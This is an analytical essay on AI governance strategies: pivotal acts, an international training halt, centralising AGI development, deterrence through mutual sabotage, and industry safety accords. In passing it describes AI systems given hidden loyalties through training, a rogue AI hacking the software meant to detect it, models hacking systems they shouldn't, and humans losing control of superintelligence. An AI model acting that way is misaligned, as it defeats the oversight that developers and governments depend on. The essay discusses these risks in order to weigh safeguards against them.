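Critch accepts the first two steps, but would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. With that change, the conclusion clearly doesn't follow, because other projects might have to stop, but somebody else could stop them. The argument needs a further premise, that nobody except the first group can or will do it.

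Critch thinks this premise is false. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AI companies planning to do it themselves.

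### What the plan does before anyone acts

Critch's second objection would stand even if governments turned out to be useless. A company would have to prepare for years before it could carry out a pivotal act, and those preparations would make other institutions trust it less. It would need employees who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and those employees might come to distrust newcomers who questioned the plan. If the company ever got the technology, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before its rivals could defend themselves.

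The rivals would probably hear about the plan from former employees, and would then have a strong reason to get there first. In his second essay on the subject, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the company's own managers should be nervous, because an employee willing to break the law to sabotage other companies for the greater good might do the same to theirs.

An example with invented numbers shows how fear of a rival could make a race more dangerous. Suppose two developers are racing, and the first is careful, so its AI would have a 90% chance of being safe. If the second is equally careful, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the second hurries, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but its AI would have only a 60% chance of being safe. The second developer values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe success at r. Being careful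 is then worth 0.45 + 0.45r to it, and hurrying is worth 0.48 + 0.18r, so it should hurry only if r is below about 0.11.

A developer that expects to stay in business after losing might set r at 0.5 and take care. If it expects the winner to shut it down by force, it might set r at 0 and hurry, which raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 34%. *Claim*, an online post, makes a similar case with a two-player game in which the winner immediately controls all other AI development, but the writer hadn't checked the results carefully.

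One commenter replied that developers already have so many reasons to race that one more would make little difference. That may be true of their overall speed, but it is less convincing about safety, because a company that fears an attack may take risks it wouldn't take to protect its profits.

Another commenter worried that people would stop discussing pivotal acts if everyone treated them as villainous, which would be harmful if one turned out to be necessary. This is a good reason for researchers to be allowed to study the question openly, but not for an AI company to adopt the plan.

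### Spreading the work over many institutions

Critch still wants the world to change course. He calls the change a *pivotal outcome*, and he thinks many institutions could bring it about together through a *pivotal process*. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it.

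A process could happen gradually, and nobody would have to fear that one group was about to remake the world. Critch claims that it is safer and more practical than relying on a single institution, but he doesn't predict that it would succeed.

Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the enforcers. He said he had picked a frightening example to be frank about how frightening these things are, and that Critch's proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague.

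He is right that sharing the work doesn't remove the coercion. A country that refuses to let anyone monitor its computers will face pressure, whether from one company or thirty governments. But involving thirty governments does reduce other dangers, because any of them can object if the rest try to misuse the system. Critch's version would therefore probably do less harm, although he would have to describe it in much more detail before anyone could estimate the difference. Another commenter raised a technical problem with it. Software that could recognise a rogue AI would be complicated, so a very capable AI might be able to hack it.

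Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questions the need for a single pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But he thinks aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow.

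Some people on Yudkowsky's side answered that a collection of helpful measures might never get the world out of danger. Both sides could be right. Suppose the yearly risk is 10% and five measures each cut the remaining risk by 30%. Together they lower it to 1.7% and raise the chance of surviving for 20 years from 12% to 71%. The measures don't end the danger themselves, but they may be enough if somebody solves alignment during those 20 years.

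### Is it easier to act alone?

One commenter challenged Critch's faith in governments with the example of *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists study germs by giving them new abilities, sometimes making them more dangerous. The world hadn't banned this research, even though people had shown how dangerous it could be and suggested plenty of regulations. A ban on dangerous AI should be much harder, because AI is enormously profitable and its worst dangers are less obvious than a plague. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

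About a year later, the same commenter conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to a ban on AI research, though there was still no ban and the commenter didn't expect one.

Others thought the example was weak from the start. The United States had already imposed costly restrictions on selling AI chips to China but had done nothing comparable about germs. Governments might also take AI more seriously because it could threaten their power, whereas the Covid pandemic mostly left them stronger. One participant suggested collecting more examples to find out how often governments act, which is much better than arguing from one.

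Policy on gain-of-function research has also changed. Early in 2025, The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reported that President Trump was about to ban the research by executive order. The order he signed that May cut off federal money for the riskiest work in certain countries and suspended it in the United States until officials wrote new rules. The order isn't a worldwide ban, and it came only after a pandemic that killed millions of people and that some people blame on such research. This suggests that governments can restrict dangerous research, but may do so late and only partially.

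The commenter who had brought up gain-of-function research also told Critch that the problems on his list were beside the point, because a group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than an alliance of governments. Comparing the two plans is at least the right approach, since a plan can have many drawbacks and still be the best available.

But Christiano's essay makes the strong reply that, to overpower everyone else, the group would need an AI that Yudkowsky himself expects to kill everyone. If there is a 3% chance that it wouldn't, the plan has at most a 3% chance of working, and a campaign for an international halt with a 4% chance would be a better bet. Christiano admits that such a policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its chances are still much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of the chance that humanity survives.

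Someone more optimistic about alignment can give the plan better odds. But if the first group can probably build a safe AI, other developers might be able to as well, so there is less reason to think they must all stop.

### Ruling the world, and for how long

A group that destroyed the world's AI chips would immediately make an enemy of every government, and those governments would build new chip factories. When a critic raised this, a defender of pivotal acts agreed that destroying the chips wouldn't be enough unless something also prevented people from making more. The group would therefore have to defeat or control the armed forces of every major power, and keep doing so.

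Christiano notes that the power to restrict computers everywhere would also let the group dictate a new world order. States would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

So the better extreme in this dilemma is a singleton run by whoever controlled one AI project. A government might try this with a national AI project, which would have more legitimacy but would alarm its rivals just as much. If several groups could each act alone, the most overconfident would probably go first, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*. Defenders of the plan tend to describe how it would end the danger from rival projects, but say much less about how the group would govern afterwards.

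Stopping every other AI project might not gain a group much time, because political competition could replace competition between companies. In *a pivotal act ai might not buy a lot of time*, an online writer imagines an AI that removes all outside competition, so that people can take as long as they like to design a superintelligence. A two-thirds majority can vote to launch one. Supporters of a particular design have that majority now, but their share is shrinking every year, so they may launch while they still can, although nobody has properly checked the design for flaws.

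A reader objected that an act that didn't buy ample time wouldn't be a pivotal act. If we accept this, a pivotal act buys enough time by definition, but we still have to ask whether any group could perform one.

### From one developer to every government

By 2023, Yudkowsky was recommending a different remedy. He wrote in *Time* that governments should agree to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems and be willing to enforce the halt with military force. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the book's central claim that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

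Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He condemns such attacks, and argues that they damage the movement against superintelligence and couldn't stop AI, because other people and companies would carry on. He wants laws predictable enough that everyone can avoid punishment by obeying them. He proposes putting all the expensive chips needed for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres, where people could use them only under international supervision.

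| | The 2022 argument | The 2026 argument |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | If anyone builds superintelligence soon, it will almost certainly kill everyone | The same |
| Partial restraint | It only postpones the disaster | The same |
| Who stops the developers | The first group to control a powerful AI | Governments acting together |
| Does it take a powerful AI? | Yes | No |
| Main costs | One group overpowers the world with an AI that may kill everyone | Lost benefits, intrusive inspections and a risk of war with countries that refuse |

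The main change is which options Yudkowsky takes seriously. In 2022 he mentioned a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress only as an exception to his claim that restraint just causes delay. That halt is now his plan. He has in effect adopted Critch's amendment, because the question is now what the world allows. If the halt worked and led to a good future, it would also be a pivotal act in the original sense.

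People can also accept the argument for a less dangerous plan without being nearly certain of doom. A pivotal act with a 50% chance of killing everyone would make sense only if the chance of extinction without it was above 50%. A treaty that halved the chance of extinction but carried a 2% risk of an equally terrible war would make sense if that chance was above 4%. Scher and colleagues rely on this, arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

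Some opponents say only a worldwide tyranny could enforce such a ban. Yudkowsky replies that countries greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone obey nuclear inspectors in daily life. A law against building secret AI data centres would change little for most people.

The risk of war is a more serious drawback. Yudkowsky considers what should happen if North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear weapons, built an unmonitored data centre. He thinks other countries should try diplomacy first and, if that fails, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, and he may well be right about any one confrontation. But a halt might have to last for decades, and ten such confrontations, each with a 2% chance of nuclear war, would carry a total risk of about 18%. Yudkowsky wants governments to state the rules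 clearly in advance, which should make confrontations rarer.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have proposed an agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted AI training based on the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement's fifteen articles adds a ban on using more than 10²³ operations for *post-training*, which means training an existing model further.

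These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train another one on that scale.

Any collection of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 running at half speed would need about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and about four years to reach the banned level. A small secret group could therefore break the approval rule quite easily but would struggle to break the main ban.

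That would change if algorithms kept improving. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. After five years, a legal training run could achieve what takes 243 times as much computation today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Compliance with this ban is much harder to verify than the location of chips, and the proposal relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

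They admit a halt would have other drawbacks. It would give up useful AI and the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also make some forms of authoritarian rule easier, though they think the present course is more dangerous in this respect. They believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated these judgements in the version they published in conference proceedings that July.

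An earlier MIRI draft had a powerful international authority check compliance. The later version leaves most of the checking to the leading countries, which would use their own intelligence agencies as well as inspectors. The world would still be multipolar, with two rivals monitoring each other, so MIRI's remedy is itself a middle outcome, and it might have to last for decades. Someone who supports it can't also argue that rival powers never keep agreements when the stakes are high.

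### Does anything short of a global ban help?

Yudkowsky still makes one claim that could turn the new argument into a forced dilemma. He says a ban must be effective everywhere to "accomplish anything at all". Closing one coal-fired power station slightly reduces global warming, but he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die a little later.

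A ban could work everywhere even if some countries didn't sign it. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a country outside the agreement might not be able to get enough of them. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could persuade most other countries to join and could restrain the rest.

Yudkowsky is right that local bans don't reduce the danger in proportion to their size. But even a short delay could help, because people might use the extra time to solve alignment or agree on a wider ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think an agreement between the United States and China, without global enforcement, might gain a couple of years, and a global halt could last for decades.

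The value of these delays depends on how alignment research progresses. In the table below, a global halt lasts 20 years. The third column assumes researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment in each extra year. The last column assumes they have no chance for the first 15 years and a 10% chance each year after that.

| Who stops | Extra time | Chance of solving alignment, steady progress | Chance if it takes at least 15 years |
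|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 6 months | 5% | 0% |
| The United States and China | 2 years | 19% | 0% |
| The whole world | 20 years | 88% | 41% |

Yudkowsky is right that short delays achieve nothing directly if alignment needs at least 15 more years of research, but short delays are worth having if progress is steadier. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The global halt is far better in both cases, which supports making it the main goal but doesn't justify dismissing everything else.

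Partial measures can also make a global ban more likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that local efforts add up, and each makes it easier for other places to follow. Yudkowsky himself gives an example. When politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations, which would give those countries a reason to regulate too.

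But some partial measures could make things worse. If only the most careful developers stop, a more reckless one takes the lead. A weak law might also convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. So evaluating each proposal means asking how much time it would gain, who would lead afterwards, and whether it would make the next agreement easier.

MIRI's position is less absolute than Yudkowsky's claim. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accepts that some laws would be easier to pass and could lead to more ambitious ones. MIRI advises against taking small steps first, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. But its researchers are working on smaller steps in case governments prefer them, and Scher and colleagues include a version of the agreement that countries could introduce in stages.

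Another commenter on the 2026 essay thought that governments would agree to a halt only after a frightening demonstration of the danger, as they did with nuclear tests after the Cuban missile crisis. The commenter recommended having laws ready for that moment. Partial measures would help here too, because governments could stop training runs much faster if they already knew where their AI chips were.

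## Case three: centralise AI development or lose control of it

Governments could let only one institution build superintelligence, instead of stopping its development. Supporters argue that competing developers will eventually lose control of the technology, so one institution has to take charge before that happens.

"Lose control" can mean that a country loses control to a foreign rival that builds superintelligence first, or that humans lose control to the AI itself. A remedy for one can make the other worse, since a country hurrying to beat its rival has less time to make its AI safe.

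The word "centralise" is just as loose, and covers at least three claims:

- One country or alliance must build superintelligence before its rivals do.
- Inside that country, a single project must absorb the competing companies.
- One international body must hold the technology on behalf of many countries.

An argument for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others. The United States could try to stay ahead of China with several competing companies, as it does now. Setting up an international body that included China would mean giving up the aim of beating it.

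| | One country must win | One project must absorb its rivals | One international body must hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse extreme | An authoritarian rival dominates the world | Companies cut corners, or a rival steals their models | States race until one dominates or an AI escapes |
| Why the middle would collapse | A small lead becomes decisive | Companies can't secure or manage superintelligence | No state trusts another to hold it alone |
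| Main price | A faster race, and perhaps a war | Very few people hold enormous power | The body may become a world government |

### One country must win

The best-known case for the first claim is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AGI by about 2027, and thought that AI systems doing AI research could turn it into superintelligence within roughly another year. The argument for an American victory has four main premises:

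1. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. China can still compete for it, especially by stealing American research.
3. The world would be much worse off if an authoritarian state got there first.
4. A long lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage to work on safety, but a short one wouldn't.

Aschenbrenner thought an arms-control treaty would be too fragile, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He argued that the United States should offer China a deal only once it was clearly winning. So even his plan ends in a deal between rivals, though the United States would dictate most of the terms.

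The fourth premise connects victory with safety, but a country that speeds up to lengthen its lead also reaches the dangerous stage sooner. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months with China six months behind, or could rush and reach it in 15 months with China 12 months behind. Rushing would give American researchers 27 months to work on alignment before China reaches AGI, instead of 30.

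Rushing could still be right if the later months are more valuable, perhaps because researchers can study nearly finished systems and use them as assistants. On these numbers, each month of the lead has to be worth more than one and a half ordinary months, which seems quite possible. But the plan also depends on American leaders using their lead for safety rather than to get even further ahead.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the race it describes. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to humanity's existence because they treated them as matters of national security rather than as dangers to everyone. The objection has force if a rival's plans depend on what it hears. If Chinese leaders learn that Americans intend to win and then set terms, they have a reason to hurry. The objection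 has much less force if China would race at full speed anyway. The essay could also be accurate even if publishing it did some harm.

Some of the essay's forecasts are now old enough to check. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 most of the essay's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course, but most of its political proposals had made no progress. American companies had not merged voluntarily, the democracies had not formed a co-ordinated coalition, and the US government had loosened export controls. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is still open. The record already shows that AI can advance about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected without pushing governments to centralise it at the same pace.

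### One project must absorb its rivals

The second claim rests on a remark in the same essay: "No startup can handle superintelligence." On this view, private companies can't keep foreign spies out, can't risk slowing down while competitors are close behind, and shouldn't command something more powerful than an army.

Each of these problems is real, but a merger is only one possible remedy. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examine what a merger would change. The work is a rough research note, and they say they are less confident in it than usual.

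They first consider how centralising would affect racing. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but they find the effect on the race with China hard to predict. Pooling chips and researchers might speed up American progress and widen the lead, which could relieve some of the pressure to race. A single project could also alarm China into speeding up, and bureaucracy could slow American progress. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide here because no private companies were close to building an atomic bomb when it began.

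One commenter on the note made a stronger case for merging. If each AGI project is a ball drawn from an urn that contains some fatal ones, fewer projects mean fewer draws. Suppose there are five American projects and one Chinese project, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 26%. Merging the American projects leaves two projects and lowers the total risk to just under 10%.

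But the 5% may not stay fixed. If the merger frightened China, and the two remaining projects hurried so much that each had more than a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be higher than before the merger. In the racing model described earlier, risk rises with the enmity between teams as well as with their number. The projects' risks may not be independent either. If every developer uses similar methods with the same hidden flaw, all six projects will fail for the same reason, and reducing their number will achieve very little.

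Security at first seems to clearly favour merging. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance every year of losing its best model to spies. The chance that at least one of them does is 41% a year, and if the companies are nearly level, one theft is enough to bring the thief close to the frontier. A single project would be an improvement even if it were three times as likely as each company to lose its model. Hadshar and Davidson note that it would give attackers fewer ways in.

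But a government could get most of this benefit without a merger. If compulsory security standards reduced each company's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to just under 10%. Anyone arguing for a merger therefore has to show that separate companies couldn't meet the standards, perhaps because each would cut costs when inspectors weren't checking.

The deciding consideration for Hadshar and Davidson is concentration of power. Rival companies can hire away one another's staff, expose one another's failures and offer customers an alternative. If they merged, the people running the project would answer only to the government, or only to themselves if the government ran it. In their note, which Forethought published, Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, and tentatively guess that it would be bad. They recommend work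 that would make either one project or several go better, rather than work to bring about a merger.

That conclusion is weak, but it is enough to defeat a forced dilemma. Someone who says the companies must merge is asking people to give up a great deal, and two researchers who looked carefully at what people would get in return couldn't tell whether it would be an improvement.

### How a small group could seize power

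Davidson and Hadshar developed the worry about power in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden. AI that could replace a dictator's soldiers and officials could also replace the people a plotter needs to take power. The report identifies three ways this could make a coup easier.

Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. For example, a president might commission military robots that obey every presidential command. Somebody with access to a model's training could also give it a loyalty that stayed hidden until the model was running much of the government or army. And if a few people had sole access to the most capable systems, they could use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else could.

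A merged project makes the last danger worse almost by definition, because no outsider has a comparable system. It also removes a defence against secret loyalties. Suppose that each developer's model has a 5% chance of hiding a loyalty that auditors miss. An army that runs entirely on one developer's model faces the full 5% risk. If it divides its work among three independently built models, and a plotter needs two of them to succeed, the risk falls to at most 0.7%. It is lower in practice, because two corrupted models would probably be loyal to different people.

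Keeping companies separate doesn't remove the danger, because the head of a private company that was far ahead could also plant a secret loyalty in its AI, and might face less scrutiny than a general. The proposed remedies apply to both cases. Developers and governments would adopt rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, let independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and give several bodies, such as courts and legislatures, access to strong AI of their own. Someone who still wants a single project could insist on all of these safeguards before the merger, since afterwards they would depend on the most powerful people agreeing to limit their own power.

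### One international body

The third claim is an older idea, which Baruch proposed in much the same form for uranium. In the modern version, states that fear one another's AI would build AGI together so that none has to fear coming second.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how desirable an international AGI project would be and what the best feasible version would look like. The series is unfinished, and its authors don't plan to pursue it, but it is unusually concrete. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. The series also considers what Hadshar calls the Intelsat model, after the organisation that countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought describes this model as treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project.

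Intelsat is a good example of a project that was neither purely national nor run by the United Nations. Members invested money and held votes in proportion to their stakes. The United States began with a majority, then accepted a smaller share as others joined. But a project can be called international without including every major power. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks can coexist, but if the argument for an international AGI project is that any race will be fatal, a project that leaves out China doesn't solve the problem.

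Dividing the votes is also difficult. If the United States holds more than half, the other members have little protection against it, and the project is close to an American one with foreign investors. If it holds less than half, American leaders may prefer to proceed alone, since their companies are already ahead. Requiring a larger majority for a few decisions, such as starting a training run that could produce superintelligence, might solve this problem.

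Centralising could also mean giving up much more than it seems to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough jump in AI capability, the first project to build AGI would gradually become a world government without anyone having planned it. If so, the treaty that sets up the project is in effect a world constitution, and people should judge it as one. But the same note also describes a much less dramatic possibility, in which progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and the project is just another large technology organisation.

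### Deterrence as a middle outcome

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rival states to avoid all three kinds of centralisation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

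The reasoning is that a state which sees a rival racing to build superintelligence has two reasons to be afraid. The rival may succeed and dominate everyone, or it may lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. The state can therefore threaten to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalating as far as missile strikes on data centres. Because each side knows the other can do this, neither tries to race ahead. The authors think this already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers.

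*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states would have to work to keep deterrence stable. They would have to tell one another how they would respond to particular provocations, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside those centres. The paper also proposes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the prediction into three parts, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

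| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

The total is sensitive to modest disagreements. Someone who put each step at 80% would get 51%. The total is also the chance that deterrence delays AI by at least six months. As Delaney says, whether the arrangement would then last for years or decades is a further question that depends mostly on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.

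Critics have concentrated on detection, thresholds and escalation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that detection and thresholds both depend on there being some level of AI progress that rivals can watch for and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. This is harder than nuclear deterrence because, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and no such event marks the start of a bid for superintelligence. A state could gradually add chips and lengthen its training runs without doing anything dramatic enough to justify an attack.

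Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has wanted to test that threshold.

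This is a fair answer to the claim that deterrence needs an exact threshold, but it doesn't address speed. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance each month of noticing a recursion and needs two months to respond. Its chance of noticing in time is 97% if the recursion takes 12 months to produce superintelligence, 76% if it takes six, 30% if it takes three, and zero if it takes two. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years. They reply that if the recursion is faster than projected, inspections could support an earlier line with more margin. This is plausible, but states would have to agree to inspections first.

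The two sides of the escalation debate are partly making different comparisons. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a regime in which nuclear powers threaten to attack one another's property, which critics call dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race itself, because frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had written about it, and that agreed steps and open channels should make a mistaken attack less likely. That seems right if states would think of sabotage on their own. But Delaney notes that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside present norms, so a campaign to make them respectable could also cause attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

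*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts deterrence as one promising strategy but doubts that it could permanently halt progress. It also warns that if developers made their systems very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and each side would have to choose between a serious act of war and doing nothing.

Deterrence conflicts directly with the security argument for a single national project, so a government can't simply adopt both. Aschenbrenner wants American AI behind the best defences in the world. Deterrence works best when each side's projects are somewhat exposed, and Delaney suggests that its supporters might favour policies such as avoiding the very highest level of cybersecurity. But poor security lets a rival steal the model as well as interrupt the project.

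Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states built something easier to verify. They don't claim it would last indefinitely. It only has to survive a fairly short period, and the main threats to its stability are a secret breakthrough, a sudden improvement in defences, and a false alarm. Inspectors would help with all three, so deterrence is more promising as a way to reach an agreement than as a replacement for one.

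### Does a lead run away or shrink?

If nobody can pull far ahead, no country needs to win and nobody has much reason to sabotage a rival. Most of the arguments above therefore depend on whether a small lead grows into a large one.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a developer's lead could keep growing once AI does all the research, because the first developer to automate could use its systems to build better ones, which would do the research faster still. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." They were answering Wildeford and Delaney, who thought the United States and China were probably only months apart and so doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies have repeatedly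 overtaken each other.

Even a lead that small can become a rapidly widening capability gap, because the same lead in months means a bigger difference in capability when capability doubles faster. Suppose the leader takes 12 months to double its capability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower goes through the same steps, always three months later.

| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
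|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 23.9 | 256 | 7.8 | 33 |

This race looks close for a year and a half. The leader pulls away in the last three months, although the follower's lag in time never grows. Both theories predict small gaps between developers until research speeds up, so a long record of small gaps is weak evidence that they will stay small.

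The result changes if something limits the acceleration. If doublings never take less than a month, because experiments need chips and chips need factories, the ratio between the leader and a follower three months behind settles at eight. If doublings never take less than three months, it settles at two. If progress reaches a ceiling, the follower catches up three months after the leader reaches it.

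A follower might also move faster than the leader did, because it can copy published ideas, hire people who know what worked, or steal the model itself. Delaney thinks a slow acceleration or continued theft could prevent a large lead from ever forming. But China has fewer advanced chips, so it might be unable to keep up even with an identical model. The leader could also use its advantage to sabotage the follower. Those who expect the leader to pull away and those who expect the follower to catch up disagree mainly about how strong these effects are.

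The most useful current evidence is about how much AI research AI can do. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 29 November. According to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares in the company. That is a lot of automated work, but the figure measures how much AI the company uses. We would also need to know how much faster its research is going.

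If AI did 90% of the steps in a research project instantly and people did the other 10% at the old speed, the project would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go 100 times as fast. Close to full automation, small changes in the remaining human work make a very large difference, so heavy but incomplete automation is compatible with a runaway starting soon or not starting for years. The British government takes seriously the possibility that it will start soon. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Andy Burnham's view, after talking to the Institute and the heads of AI companies, that AI development could be approaching a point where it involves little or no human work.

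Even a very large lead in research isn't yet a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with the lower level could cripple a rival's infrastructure or win conventional battles but would still fear that rival's nuclear weapons. Only the higher level, a "strategic monopoly", would remove that fear, for example by finding every hidden submarine or intercepting every missile.

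The higher level is hard to meet. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, and a defence that stopped 99% of them would let six through. Delaney adds that states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a clever attack on the missiles might leave dozens working. A superintelligence might overcome all this with inventions nobody has thought of, but it would have to do so before the rival noticed and before the follower caught up, and it might have to build a great deal of equipment first. The argument that the first developer wins everything combines a claim about software with a claim about factories and submarines, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

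A runaway lead would still be unsafe. According to the Institute's letter, as Faisal reports it, there is no known method for making an AI model consistently act as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will work on more capable systems. If those systems arrive during a runaway, the leader may be the first to lose control of them, which is the outcome centralisation was supposed to prevent.

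### Arrangements between the extremes

People have already proposed, and in one case signed, arrangements that neither put AI under one authority nor leave developers entirely free.

Bostrom suggested another option in "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" (2025). One or more private companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government, with stronger corporate governance than usual, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. A country that owned part of the winning company would have less to fear from losing the race. Nobody would have to create a new international body, because investors and courts already know how shares work.

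The model's weakness is that the host government might seize the company once it became powerful enough. For example, suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning a race worth 100, and the race has a 30% chance of ending in disaster, which is worth nothing. Racing is worth 14 to the country. A 20% share in a joint venture with a 10% chance of disaster is worth 18, so the country should buy shares. But if it thinks the host government is more than 22% likely to take those shares, it should race. Bostrom therefore wants the host to give unusually strong guarantees to foreign shareholders, but a government that had gained a decisive strategic advantage could break them without consequences.

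The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has signatures. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems they shouldn't
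- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The original text had no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place, and it will "aim" for the board committee to have met.

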